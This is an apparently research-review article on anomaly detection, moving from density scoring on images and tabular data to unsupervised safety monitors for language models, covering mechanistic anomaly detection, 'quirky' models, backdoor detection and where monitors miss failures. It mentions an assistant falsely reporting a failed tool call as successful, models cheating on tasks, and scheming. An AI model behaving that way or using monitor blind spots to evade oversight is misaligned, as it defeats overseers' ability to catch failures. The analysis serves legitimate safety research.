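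The change of coordinates also affected how well the autoencoder and the flow detected the signal, though less than in the Gaussian test. The autoencoder's performance changed more than the flow's, perhaps because its score is only indirectly related to density. The classifier again performed the same in both coordinate systems. Another pair of common jet measurements gave similar but smaller differences.

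This is the best evidence that an ordinary preprocessing step can change what density scoring flags. Masses and logarithms are both reasonable choices, and the background data give no reason to prefer either. Kasieczka and colleagues still value methods that need no examples of anomalies, because they work even when the signal is too rare for a classifier to learn from. They recommend trying several coordinate systems when estimating how sensitive such a method is.

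### Density in the features of a network

Image classifiers turn a picture into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, just before they choose a label. Two 2025 papers examine whether density scoring works better on features than on pixels. Both use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step and can be used to calculate a density almost exactly.

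Järve and colleagues, who proved that density scoring is optimal when anomalies are uniformly distributed, applied it to the features of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The classifier reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features. They compared their density score with six leading methods that use the same kind of classifier and no examples of anomalies. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

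| Normal data | Anomalies | Density of features | Six rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.933 | 0.735 to 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.741 to 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.731 | 0.722 to 0.792 |
| ImageNet-200 | Two sets of similar photographs | 0.522 | 0.787 to 0.837 |

In the run whose densities Järve and colleagues plot, the AUROC in the second row is 0.869. The first row matters most here, because density models of pixels typically score below 0.2 on the same pair of datasets. Järve and colleagues did not train a density model on pixels, so they did not measure this improvement directly. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison, using diffusion models for both pixels and features. The model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave house numbers higher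 density than CIFAR-10 images, while the model trained on ResNet-18 features mostly gave them lower density.

The second and third rows show that success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other, even though both datasets contain the same kind of photograph. In the third row, unseen CIFAR-100 photographs had noticeably lower densities than the training photographs. Järve and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would make normal images look anomalous.

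The failure on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 categories, is harder to interpret. Rival methods succeeded with the same features, so the features must contain enough information to detect these anomalies. Järve and colleagues think their diffusion model may have been too small for so many categories. A simple Gaussian with independent coordinates, fitted to the same features, reached 0.709, which supports this explanation. The poor result is therefore probably due at least partly to estimation error, and we can't tell from it how well the exact density would have done.

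Ding and colleagues compared four encoders, the networks that produce the features, while keeping the detection method the same. They used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, as normal data. MAE, DINO and DINOv2 learned without labels, and the fourth encoder, a vision transformer (ViT), learned from labelled images.

| Encoder | Textures | iNaturalist (species) | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
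|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.891 | 0.414 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.966 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.932 |
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.914 | 0.952 |

With MAE features, density scoring did worse than chance at detecting iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, but with DINOv2 features it was nearly perfect. Ding and colleagues also tried two other detection methods that need no labels. For each of the three label-free encoders, the three methods' averages differed by less than 0.03, while averages for different encoders differed by up to 0.29. In this comparison, the choice of representation mattered much more than the choice of detection method.

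The best encoder also depended on the anomalies. DINO was the best of the four encoders at detecting textures but third on each of the other sets. Ding and colleagues treated tissue without tumours as normal, and density scoring detected tumours with an AUROC of 0.613 on DINO features and 0.894 on features from Uni, an encoder trained on images of tissue.

Both papers conclude that density scoring is not inherently flawed. This does not refute Le Lan and Dinh, because their invariance principle does not apply to these encoders, which are not invertible. An encoder trained on labels keeps the differences between images that matter for those labels and drops many others. This selection helps density scoring, but it comes from the labels and the encoder's training, and a density model of pixels cannot supply it.

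The encoders may even have learned something about the anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 54 image classifiers and found that performance rose sharply among those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection that includes the photographs in one of their anomaly sets. Good results with an encoder trained on very broad data are therefore weak evidence that it can detect anomalies unlike anything in those data.

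### Different anomalies need different features

Li and colleagues also measured how much of a detector's error comes from missing information and how much from failing to use the information available. They compared three detectors on every combination of four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K and three sets of anomalies: textures, iNaturalist plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet-1K's thousand categories.

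1. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each normal category and flags points far from all of them, measuring distance relative to the spread of the data. This is approximately density scoring under a mixture of Gaussians.
2. The second detector is the same, but it keeps only the most useful directions in feature space. Li and colleagues found these with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to normal images and anomalies together, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC.
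3. The third, which they call the oracle, is a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal images and anomalies.

They treat the oracle's remaining errors as irreducible, meaning that no detector based on these features could avoid them. This is a little too strong, since the oracle separates the two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better. But the oracle is a useful comparison because, unlike an ordinary detector, it was trained on the anomalies.

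Keeping only the useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it almost closed the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. So the representation usually contained the information the detector needed, but irrelevant features obscured it.

Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian with 100 coordinates, and anomalies are shifted by 3 in the first coordinate. Density scoring on all 100 coordinates has an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift. The AUROC is 0.97 if we keep only the first coordinate and 0.5 if we keep only the second.

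An operator with no example anomalies would still have to know which feature directions to keep. Li and colleagues tested whether directions chosen using one set of anomalies also work for others. With features from a small vision transformer, they kept the 32 main directions of ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD combined. The Mahalanobis detector became better at finding ImageNet-OOD photographs but much worse at finding textures, plants and animals. Two methods that try to discount irrelevant features using only normal data brought little or no improvement for the vision transformers.

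Of the experiments here, this one best matches the conclusion that normal data do not determine which points are anomalies. The classifier and its normal images stayed the same, but the best way to measure distance between images changed with the anomalies. Li and colleagues chose the number of directions by looking at the detection results, so the 10-point gain is an optimistic estimate of what even a well-informed operator could achieve.

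### When the features leave out the difference

Selecting directions cannot help when the network never learned the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of unseen images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

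None of the network's three categories required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A larger network trained on more varied data learns more of these differences, but the improvement is slow. Even with the largest encoder that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle had more than 5 percentage points of error on ImageNet-OOD.

Adding a category for "anything else" has a similar limit, because it helps mostly with anomalies that resemble the examples collected for it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of two normal categories, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of other things. It recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, probably because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

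Li and colleagues argue that current detection methods fail because they answer the wrong question, not because detection is inherently difficult. Nobody would confuse a dog with a car or a truck. Some methods test whether an input has unusual features, and others test whether the classifier's label is uncertain. But a model can extract the same features from a dog as from a truck, and a classifier can confidently label the dog a truck. Density models estimate how probable the input is among normal data, but detection requires the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

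Even a detector designed to estimate the probability that an input is anomalous cannot learn it from normal data alone, because that probability depends on the ratio of the anomalous density to the normal density. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" category needs examples representative of the inputs the detector will be used on, and that this is often unrealistic. A person can easily spot a dog among trucks because they already know what dogs and trucks are.

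### Whether a better density model detects better

A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting anomalies, which should not happen if density were the right criterion. Li and colleagues give a small example in which normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, anomalies follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect density model peaks at 0 and flags points far from 0 on either side, with an AUROC of 0.86. A model that peaks far to the left fits the normal data very poorly, but it reaches an AUROC of 0.92 because it flags points further to the right first, which is the order given by the density ratio.

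They found the same conflict in real features. They started with the Mahalanobis detector's mixture of Gaussians on ImageNet-1K features and gradually replaced the measured spread and correlations with equal spread in every direction. As they did, the model fitted normal images steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD photographs steadily better. Among flow models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted faces best were not consistently best at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

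Ding and colleagues report the opposite. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, choosing the number of layers, learning rate and training time at random, and the models that fitted normal images better also detected anomalies better. Järve and colleagues found that their diffusion model beat three simpler density estimators on both CIFAR datasets but lost to the plain Gaussian on ImageNet-200.

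These results are consistent with one another because each concerns particular features and anomalies. A better density model helps when the anomalies lie where normal data are sparse in the chosen representation, and DINOv2 seems to place most of the tested anomalies there. When anomalies lie elsewhere, a more accurate density model can give a worse anomaly score. Someone with only normal data can check how well a model fits but cannot tell which case applies.

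### Forty-seven tables of data

Most of these experiments use images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested density scoring on tabular data. They trained a simple normalizing flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly detection problems, and compared it with 13 other detectors.

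The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858 against 0.836 for the next-best method. It scored below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where its AUROC was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5 on yeast, and the best of the 13 reached only 0.632.

Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC is not enough to show that density scoring has failed in the way it does on images, because some datasets are hard for every method. They propose a relative definition with two conditions:

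- More than a chosen share of the rival methods must have a higher AUROC than the density model.
- The smallest lead among these better rivals must exceed a chosen margin.

By this definition, none of the 47 datasets is a failure at any of the margins from 0.3 to 0.6 used in the main analysis. The second condition is lenient, because a single rival that leads the flow by a tiny amount is enough to rule out a failure. On yeast, one rival led by only 0.0002. The conclusion holds without this leniency, since no rival led the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. A reader who rejects the definition can instead count the datasets on which the AUROC fell below 0.5, and there was one out of 47.

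They attribute the difference mainly to the number of coordinates, along with correlations weaker than those between neighbouring pixels and a network architecture not designed for images. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns. In the earlier example, where anomalies have the same mean as normal data and half the standard deviation, the AUROC of density scoring falls from 0.30 with one coordinate to 0.02 with ten, because every extra coordinate adds to the anomalies' advantage in density.

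Kim and colleagues also tested this on images by reducing each to a smaller number of roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. This weakened the reversal, but the AUROC was still below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The study is good evidence that density scoring often works on the columns people choose to record. It does not test how the results depend on coordinates, because its main preprocessing step rescales each column linearly, which does not change how points rank by density. Replacing skewed columns with their logarithms, as physicists do with jet masses, might give different results on the same 47 tables. The columns are also not arbitrary, since people usually measure what they expect to matter.

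### Looking for patterns in the noise

In a last approach, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, train a normalizing flow and examine the noise vector it maps each image to, instead of the image's density. If the flow is perfect, the coordinates of a normal image's vector are independent standard Gaussian values. A CIFAR-10 image then gives 3,072 such values, enough to run statistical tests on a single image.

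The method runs one test that compares the distribution of the values with the bell curve, and another that checks for correlations between values at different positions by testing whether some frequencies are much stronger than in random noise. It converts each result to a percentile among the results for normal images and uses the larger percentile as the anomaly score. Calibrating the score on normal images sets the false-alarm rate.

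The tests would catch the broken sensor that passes the typicality test, because a thousand identical readings do not follow a bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues trained the method on one of CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces and tested it on another. They report that it consistently detected anomalies better than density scoring, a typicality test and a method that combines several statistics, and that it avoids the bias towards simple images.

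The method's results still depend on the coordinates of the noise. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so adding a rotation after the flow gives an equally good model of normal data. Some rotation turns the vector of a thousand ones into a vector of the same length whose entries look like random draws, and that vector would pass both tests. The method therefore relies on the trained network arranging its noise so that anomalies produce visible patterns, which a perfect fit to normal data does not guarantee. Choosing which patterns to test for is also like deciding whether to count heads or switches between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. The experiments suggest that the two patterns tested are useful for photographs.

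Comparing images of different sizes requires resizing some of them, and the choice of which to resize can greatly affect the results. Bomatter and colleagues cite the example of DiffPath, a detector based on a diffusion model. Its developers tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs and higher-resolution celebrity faces. The AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector had apparently been responding to the blur. Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrank the larger images in their own comparisons. Le Lan and Dinh worried about this kind of transformation, which someone applies for convenience before the detector receives the data.

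## What this means for unsupervised safety monitoring

An unsupervised monitor learns how an AI system normally behaves, without labelled examples of harm, and flags departures from that behaviour. It may learn from the system's outputs or from its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring AI agents, defines the task as finding problematic behaviour without specifying its categories in advance.

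Unsupervised monitoring is attractive because nobody can collect examples of a failure nobody has foreseen. Developers often screen conversations with a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how a guard model can miss a new kind of failure. In the training data, every call that an assistant made to an outside program succeeded, and those conversations were labelled safe. When a call later failed and the assistant told the user it had worked, the guard model classified the conversation as safe. A detector that checked whether the conversation resembled the training data flagged it because of the error message.

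But such a detector has the same problem as density scoring, because normal data do not determine which departures matter.

### How many records and which ones

Suppose an operator has 10 million records of an AI system's behaviour and can examine only 1% of them. A monitor that flags the 1% with the highest anomaly scores flags 100,000 records whatever representation it uses, but which records it flags depends on the representation.

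If the sets of records flagged under two representations overlapped by 20%, as the sets for jet masses and their logarithms did, switching representations would replace 80,000 of the 100,000 flagged records. If 500 of the 10 million records contain a failure that nobody foresaw, one representation might catch all 500 and another none, though the operator would see 100,000 flags either way.

### Choices that act as coordinates

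Anyone who builds a monitor from activations has to make several choices before computing a score. Some of these choices discard information, so the invariance principle does not apply to them, but they still affect the ranking, as a change of coordinates does.

One choice is which layer of the model to monitor. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids picking a single layer by measuring how the activations change from each layer to the next. For comparison, it also trains classifiers on labelled examples of misbehaviour, and these relied mostly on the late layers. An operator without labelled examples would not know in advance which layers to trust.

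The designer of a monitor also chooses a summary statistic. A text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 lists of activations per layer, and the monitor usually reduces them to one. Suppose one activation follows a standard Gaussian on normal text, independently at each token.

- If a single token has the value 50, the average over the text rises by 0.05. That is only 1.6 standard deviations of the average, so it looks ordinary. The maximum, normally about 3.2, is now 50.
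- If every token shifts by 0.2, the average moves by 6.3 standard deviations, but the maximum rises only from about 3.2 to 3.4, which is well within its normal variation.

A monitor that averages will miss a brief departure, and one that takes the maximum will miss a slight but persistent one.

Scaling matters because some activations vary much more than others. Dividing each by its standard deviation on normal data gives them equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a one-standard-deviation departure is equally suspicious in each.

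Finally, the monitor needs a rule for measuring distance. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares its method with several such rules applied to activations from one chosen layer. One fits a single Gaussian to the activations, and another fits a mixture of Gaussians. A third draws a boundary around the safe examples. A fourth trains a small network to map safe inputs close to a fixed point, then measures how far from that point a new input lands.

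### What Mahalanobis distance is invariant to

The single-Gaussian rule uses Mahalanobis distance, as one of the image detectors did. For a point x and normal data with mean μ, the distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. With one feature, d(x) is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

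Mahalanobis distance survives any invertible linear change of basis. If z = Ax + b, the mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The squared distance in the new coordinates is

(x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

because (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹, and the factors of A cancel.

Even a change of units can alter which point is farthest from the mean in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 10. The points (3, 0) and (0, 10) are at Euclidean distances 3 and 10 from the mean, so the second looks more anomalous. If we express the second feature in units ten times as large, that point becomes (0, 1), and the distances are 3 and 1. The Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 1 in both cases.

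A nonlinear map can also change Mahalanobis distances. Among the exponential waiting times, a wait of 0.01 minutes lies 0.99 standard deviations from the mean and a wait of 3 minutes lies 2.00. On the logarithmic scale, the distances are 3.14 and 1.31 standard deviations, so the shorter wait is now farther from the mean.

Inverting Σ is unreliable when there are many features and few examples, so engineers often add a small constant λ to every variance first, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* does. The distance is then no longer invariant to every linear transformation of the features. With λ = 1, the two points above have distances of 2.12 and 1.00. If we express the first feature in units ten times as large, the distances become 0.30 and 1.00, so the second point is now more anomalous. Rotating the features still doesn't change the distances, because λ is the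 same in every direction.

### Asking why the model gave an output

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed looking at a different feature, which is whether a model produced its output for the usual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Usually it predicts a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could also do so because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same, so no test on the pictures can tell the two cases apart. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

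Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that seem unusual, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. ARC notes that a model might process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally.

The reasons behind a network's output are a better candidate for something that belongs to the object itself. If we multiply one layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's incoming weights by 10, the network computes the same outputs in the same way. A definition based on reasons should ignore that change, but the Euclidean distance between activations would change.

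ARC sketches a detection rule for the simple case in which the possible reasons are separate and their shares of the training data are known. The operator chooses a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons, such as tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new case if at least one of these sets leaves out the reason behind it.

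With ε = 0.001, the result depends on how often thefts occurred in training:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share when training includes thefts | Share when thefts are very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.9000 | 0.9994 |
| A defence stops a thief | 0.0999 | 0.0005 |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In the middle column, every candidate set has to include the first two reasons, so the rule passes a successful defence and flags tampering. In the right column, the first reason alone accounts for 99.94% of cases, so it forms a candidate set by itself and the rule flags both a successful defence and tampering. ARC considers such false alarms a serious problem for an AI that should find new solutions. It suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree after a successful defence because the diamond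 is there, but after tampering they agree only because the thief altered both.

The rule also depends on how someone divides the reasons. In ARC's example, a billion equally important mechanisms explain why objects stay where they are, and ε is one in a billion. Each mechanism's share is then small enough to leave out, so the rule can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. The bins for waiting times had the same problem. ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and such a definition would have to settle how to divide the reasons.

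### Tests on quirky language models

The most direct tests use language models deliberately trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models on twelve sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 537 as the answer to 412 + 25.

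They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations, combined the probes' outputs into one list, and fitted a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions. They then tested how well Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and near 1 for most tasks where the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

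These AUROCs measure only how well anomaly scores rank hard questions against one another, so they don't determine where to set the threshold. Mallen and colleagues warn that a detector fitted to easy questions may flag truthful answers to hard questions as anomalous. Suppose the anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, with averages of 0 for easy normal questions, 3 for hard normal ones and 6 for hard anomalous ones. The AUROC on hard questions is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of easy normal questions flags 75% of the hard normal ones.

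In the original task, a detector could also succeed just by noticing that the prompt did not contain the name Alice. EleutherAI, the research group behind the original tests, therefore introduced 16 names for each character and tested detectors on names they had not seen. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that the change made detection harder on some tasks. With the language model Mistral 7B, the best detector fitted only to trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.871. The best detector that also used the unlabelled test data, which contained anomalies, reached 0.936.

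In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for four tasks, first averaged over detectors and then for the best detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
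| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on the population and sentiment tasks, but on average the detectors did little better than chance on those tasks. An operator could not have identified the best detector without already knowing which examples were anomalous. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve for high-stakes ones.

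EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tests attribution patching, which estimates how much a model's answer would change if part of its internal computation were replaced. The aim was to get closer to why the model gives its answers. None of the attribution methods consistently beat methods that look only at activations, though they did notably better on one task, judging whether one sentence implies another. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that the most useful features for images depended on the anomalies.

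EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes passing Llama's activations through a normalizing flow and then scoring them for anomalies. Mahalanobis distance performed almost exactly as well as it had on the raw activations. Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.737 with the flow and 0.741 without it. So a nonlinear change of coordinates does not always change the result in practice. The flow may have been close to linear where these prompts lay, though EleutherAI did not test this and found the match somewhat surprising. Scoring by the density of the flow's target distribution did much worse, at 0.581. EleutherAI attributes this to a shift in the activations, since the flow had learned from the original Llama model and not from the retrained one.

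EleutherAI also looked for a way to predict when detection would work. The best predictor was the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, relative to the total variance. Computing it requires examples of Bob's behaviour, which an operator watching for unforeseen failures does not have. EleutherAI also tried the variance of the model's output scores, which needs no such labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in that measure. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

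### Results from 2026

Later methods have done better, mostly on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what an attacker trained it to do.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can account for an output. Their method works as follows:

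1. Create many slightly altered copies of the network by randomly perturbing its weights.
2. For each copy, measure the loss (how poorly the copy predicts an answer) on every trusted example and on the original network's own answer to the new input.
3. Calculate how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted examples.
4. Flag the input if the correlation is weak, because the network probably relied on some other mechanism.

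On backdoored image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of how well a defence works, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it detected several types of backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

This approach does not measure distances between activations, so rescaling them does not directly affect it. But it still depends on a choice of coordinates, because the random perturbations in step 1 treat all weights as having the same scale. Many networks compute the same outputs if we multiply the weights into a neuron by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. Perturbations of the same size would then produce different altered copies and could change the scores. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also state that the trusted set defines what counts as normal.

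Two other methods define normal behaviour by comparison with a second model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. Because these texts don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, the public model doesn't learn that behaviour, and the two models' activations differ more on prompts that trigger it or resemble ones that do. *Hodoscope* compares groups of agents and shows human reviewers the behaviour that is much more common in one group. For example, a powerful model may cheat on its tasks in ways that a weaker one does not, and the comparison filters out the routine actions that both share. In both methods, the second model serves some of the same purpose as the denominator in a density ratio.

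Labelled examples still help. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* reports that its unsupervised monitor let 9.4% of backdoor attacks on Llama-3-8B succeed on average, compared with 5.6% for the best classifier trained on examples of other attacks. The modest gap suggests that the unsupervised monitor found much of the useful signal. But every attack in the comparison was a backdoor, so the result is little evidence about other failures.

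Feng and colleagues tested a wider range of failures, training monitors on a restricted dataset and holding out seven kinds, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery, insecure code and scheming. A guard model alone caught 39% of these failures on average at a low false-alarm rate. Adding two detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on how improbable the text was, raised this to 45%. This was a larger gain than they got from using a guard model 20 times the size, but the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures.

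### Arguments in favour of these monitors

Unsupervised monitoring could still work if harmful behaviour is unusual on many representations at once, as a wait of 1,000 minutes stands out both in minutes and on a logarithmic scale. The theorem implies that every detector misses some anomalies, but these may not include the harmful ones. The arithmetic tasks support this defence, since several quite different detectors had an AUROC close to 1 on them. Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a detector that compares each point with its nearest neighbours. But when one such detector fails, the others are likely to fail too, as they did on Llama's population task.

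Operators can also combine detectors for different features. Suppose a failure shifts an unknown one of ten independent features by 4 standard deviations. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor that checks a single feature catches 92% of cases if it checks the right one and 1% if it doesn't. A monitor that checks all ten, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for each, catches about 76% whichever feature shifts. Detection gets worse as more features are added. With 10,000 features and the same total false-alarm rate, the monitor catches only about 19%, and it still doesn't cover features that nobody thought to include.

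Published results on combining detectors are mixed. Feng and colleagues raised detection by 6 percentage points with the combination they tried. In the quirky-model tests, detectors based on activations and on attribution patching gave partly independent signals (correlation 0.60), but simply combining them did not improve performance.

The most convincing defence of unsupervised monitoring is that a flag can prompt a review without settling whether a record is harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million records are harmful and the monitor catches 45% of them. The 100,000 flagged records then contain 450 harmful ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about 10. Reviewers would still find only one harmful record in every 220. At two minutes per record, the review would take about 3,300 hours. But they could find failures that nobody had thought to look for, and then train a classifier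 on them. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the monitor stops flagging them. ARC thinks that flagging unfamiliar situations for oversight may be enough for some purposes, but not when the harm would happen before anyone could respond.

This argument justifies examining what a monitor flags. It does not justify treating the other 9.9 million records as safe.

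### What operators should report

Le Lan and Dinh ask people who use density methods to state their assumptions. For a safety monitor, this leads to several practical demands.

Operators should state which data or model they treat as normal, who checked it and when they collected it. A monitor fitted to easy questions, English text or an earlier version of a model may flag harmless changes in difficulty, language or model version. Feng and colleagues test for false alarms caused by language, using ordinary safe conversations translated into Swahili.

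Operators should also name the features, including the layer, the summary statistic, the scaling, the distance rule and any constant added to the covariance. If an equally reasonable choice would flag a very different set of records, they should report the overlap between the two sets, which can be measured without examples of harm.

A claim that a monitor detects failures should be tested on specified types of failure that were not used to design it. Results should be reported separately for each type, at the threshold the operator will use. An average can hide that a monitor fails completely on some types, as the gap between Llama's arithmetic and population tasks shows, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

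Finally, operators should list what they did not test. They can also check a random sample of the records that the monitor passed. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 such records, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 0.1%, but that still allows for up to about 9,900 harmful records among the 9.9 million that passed.
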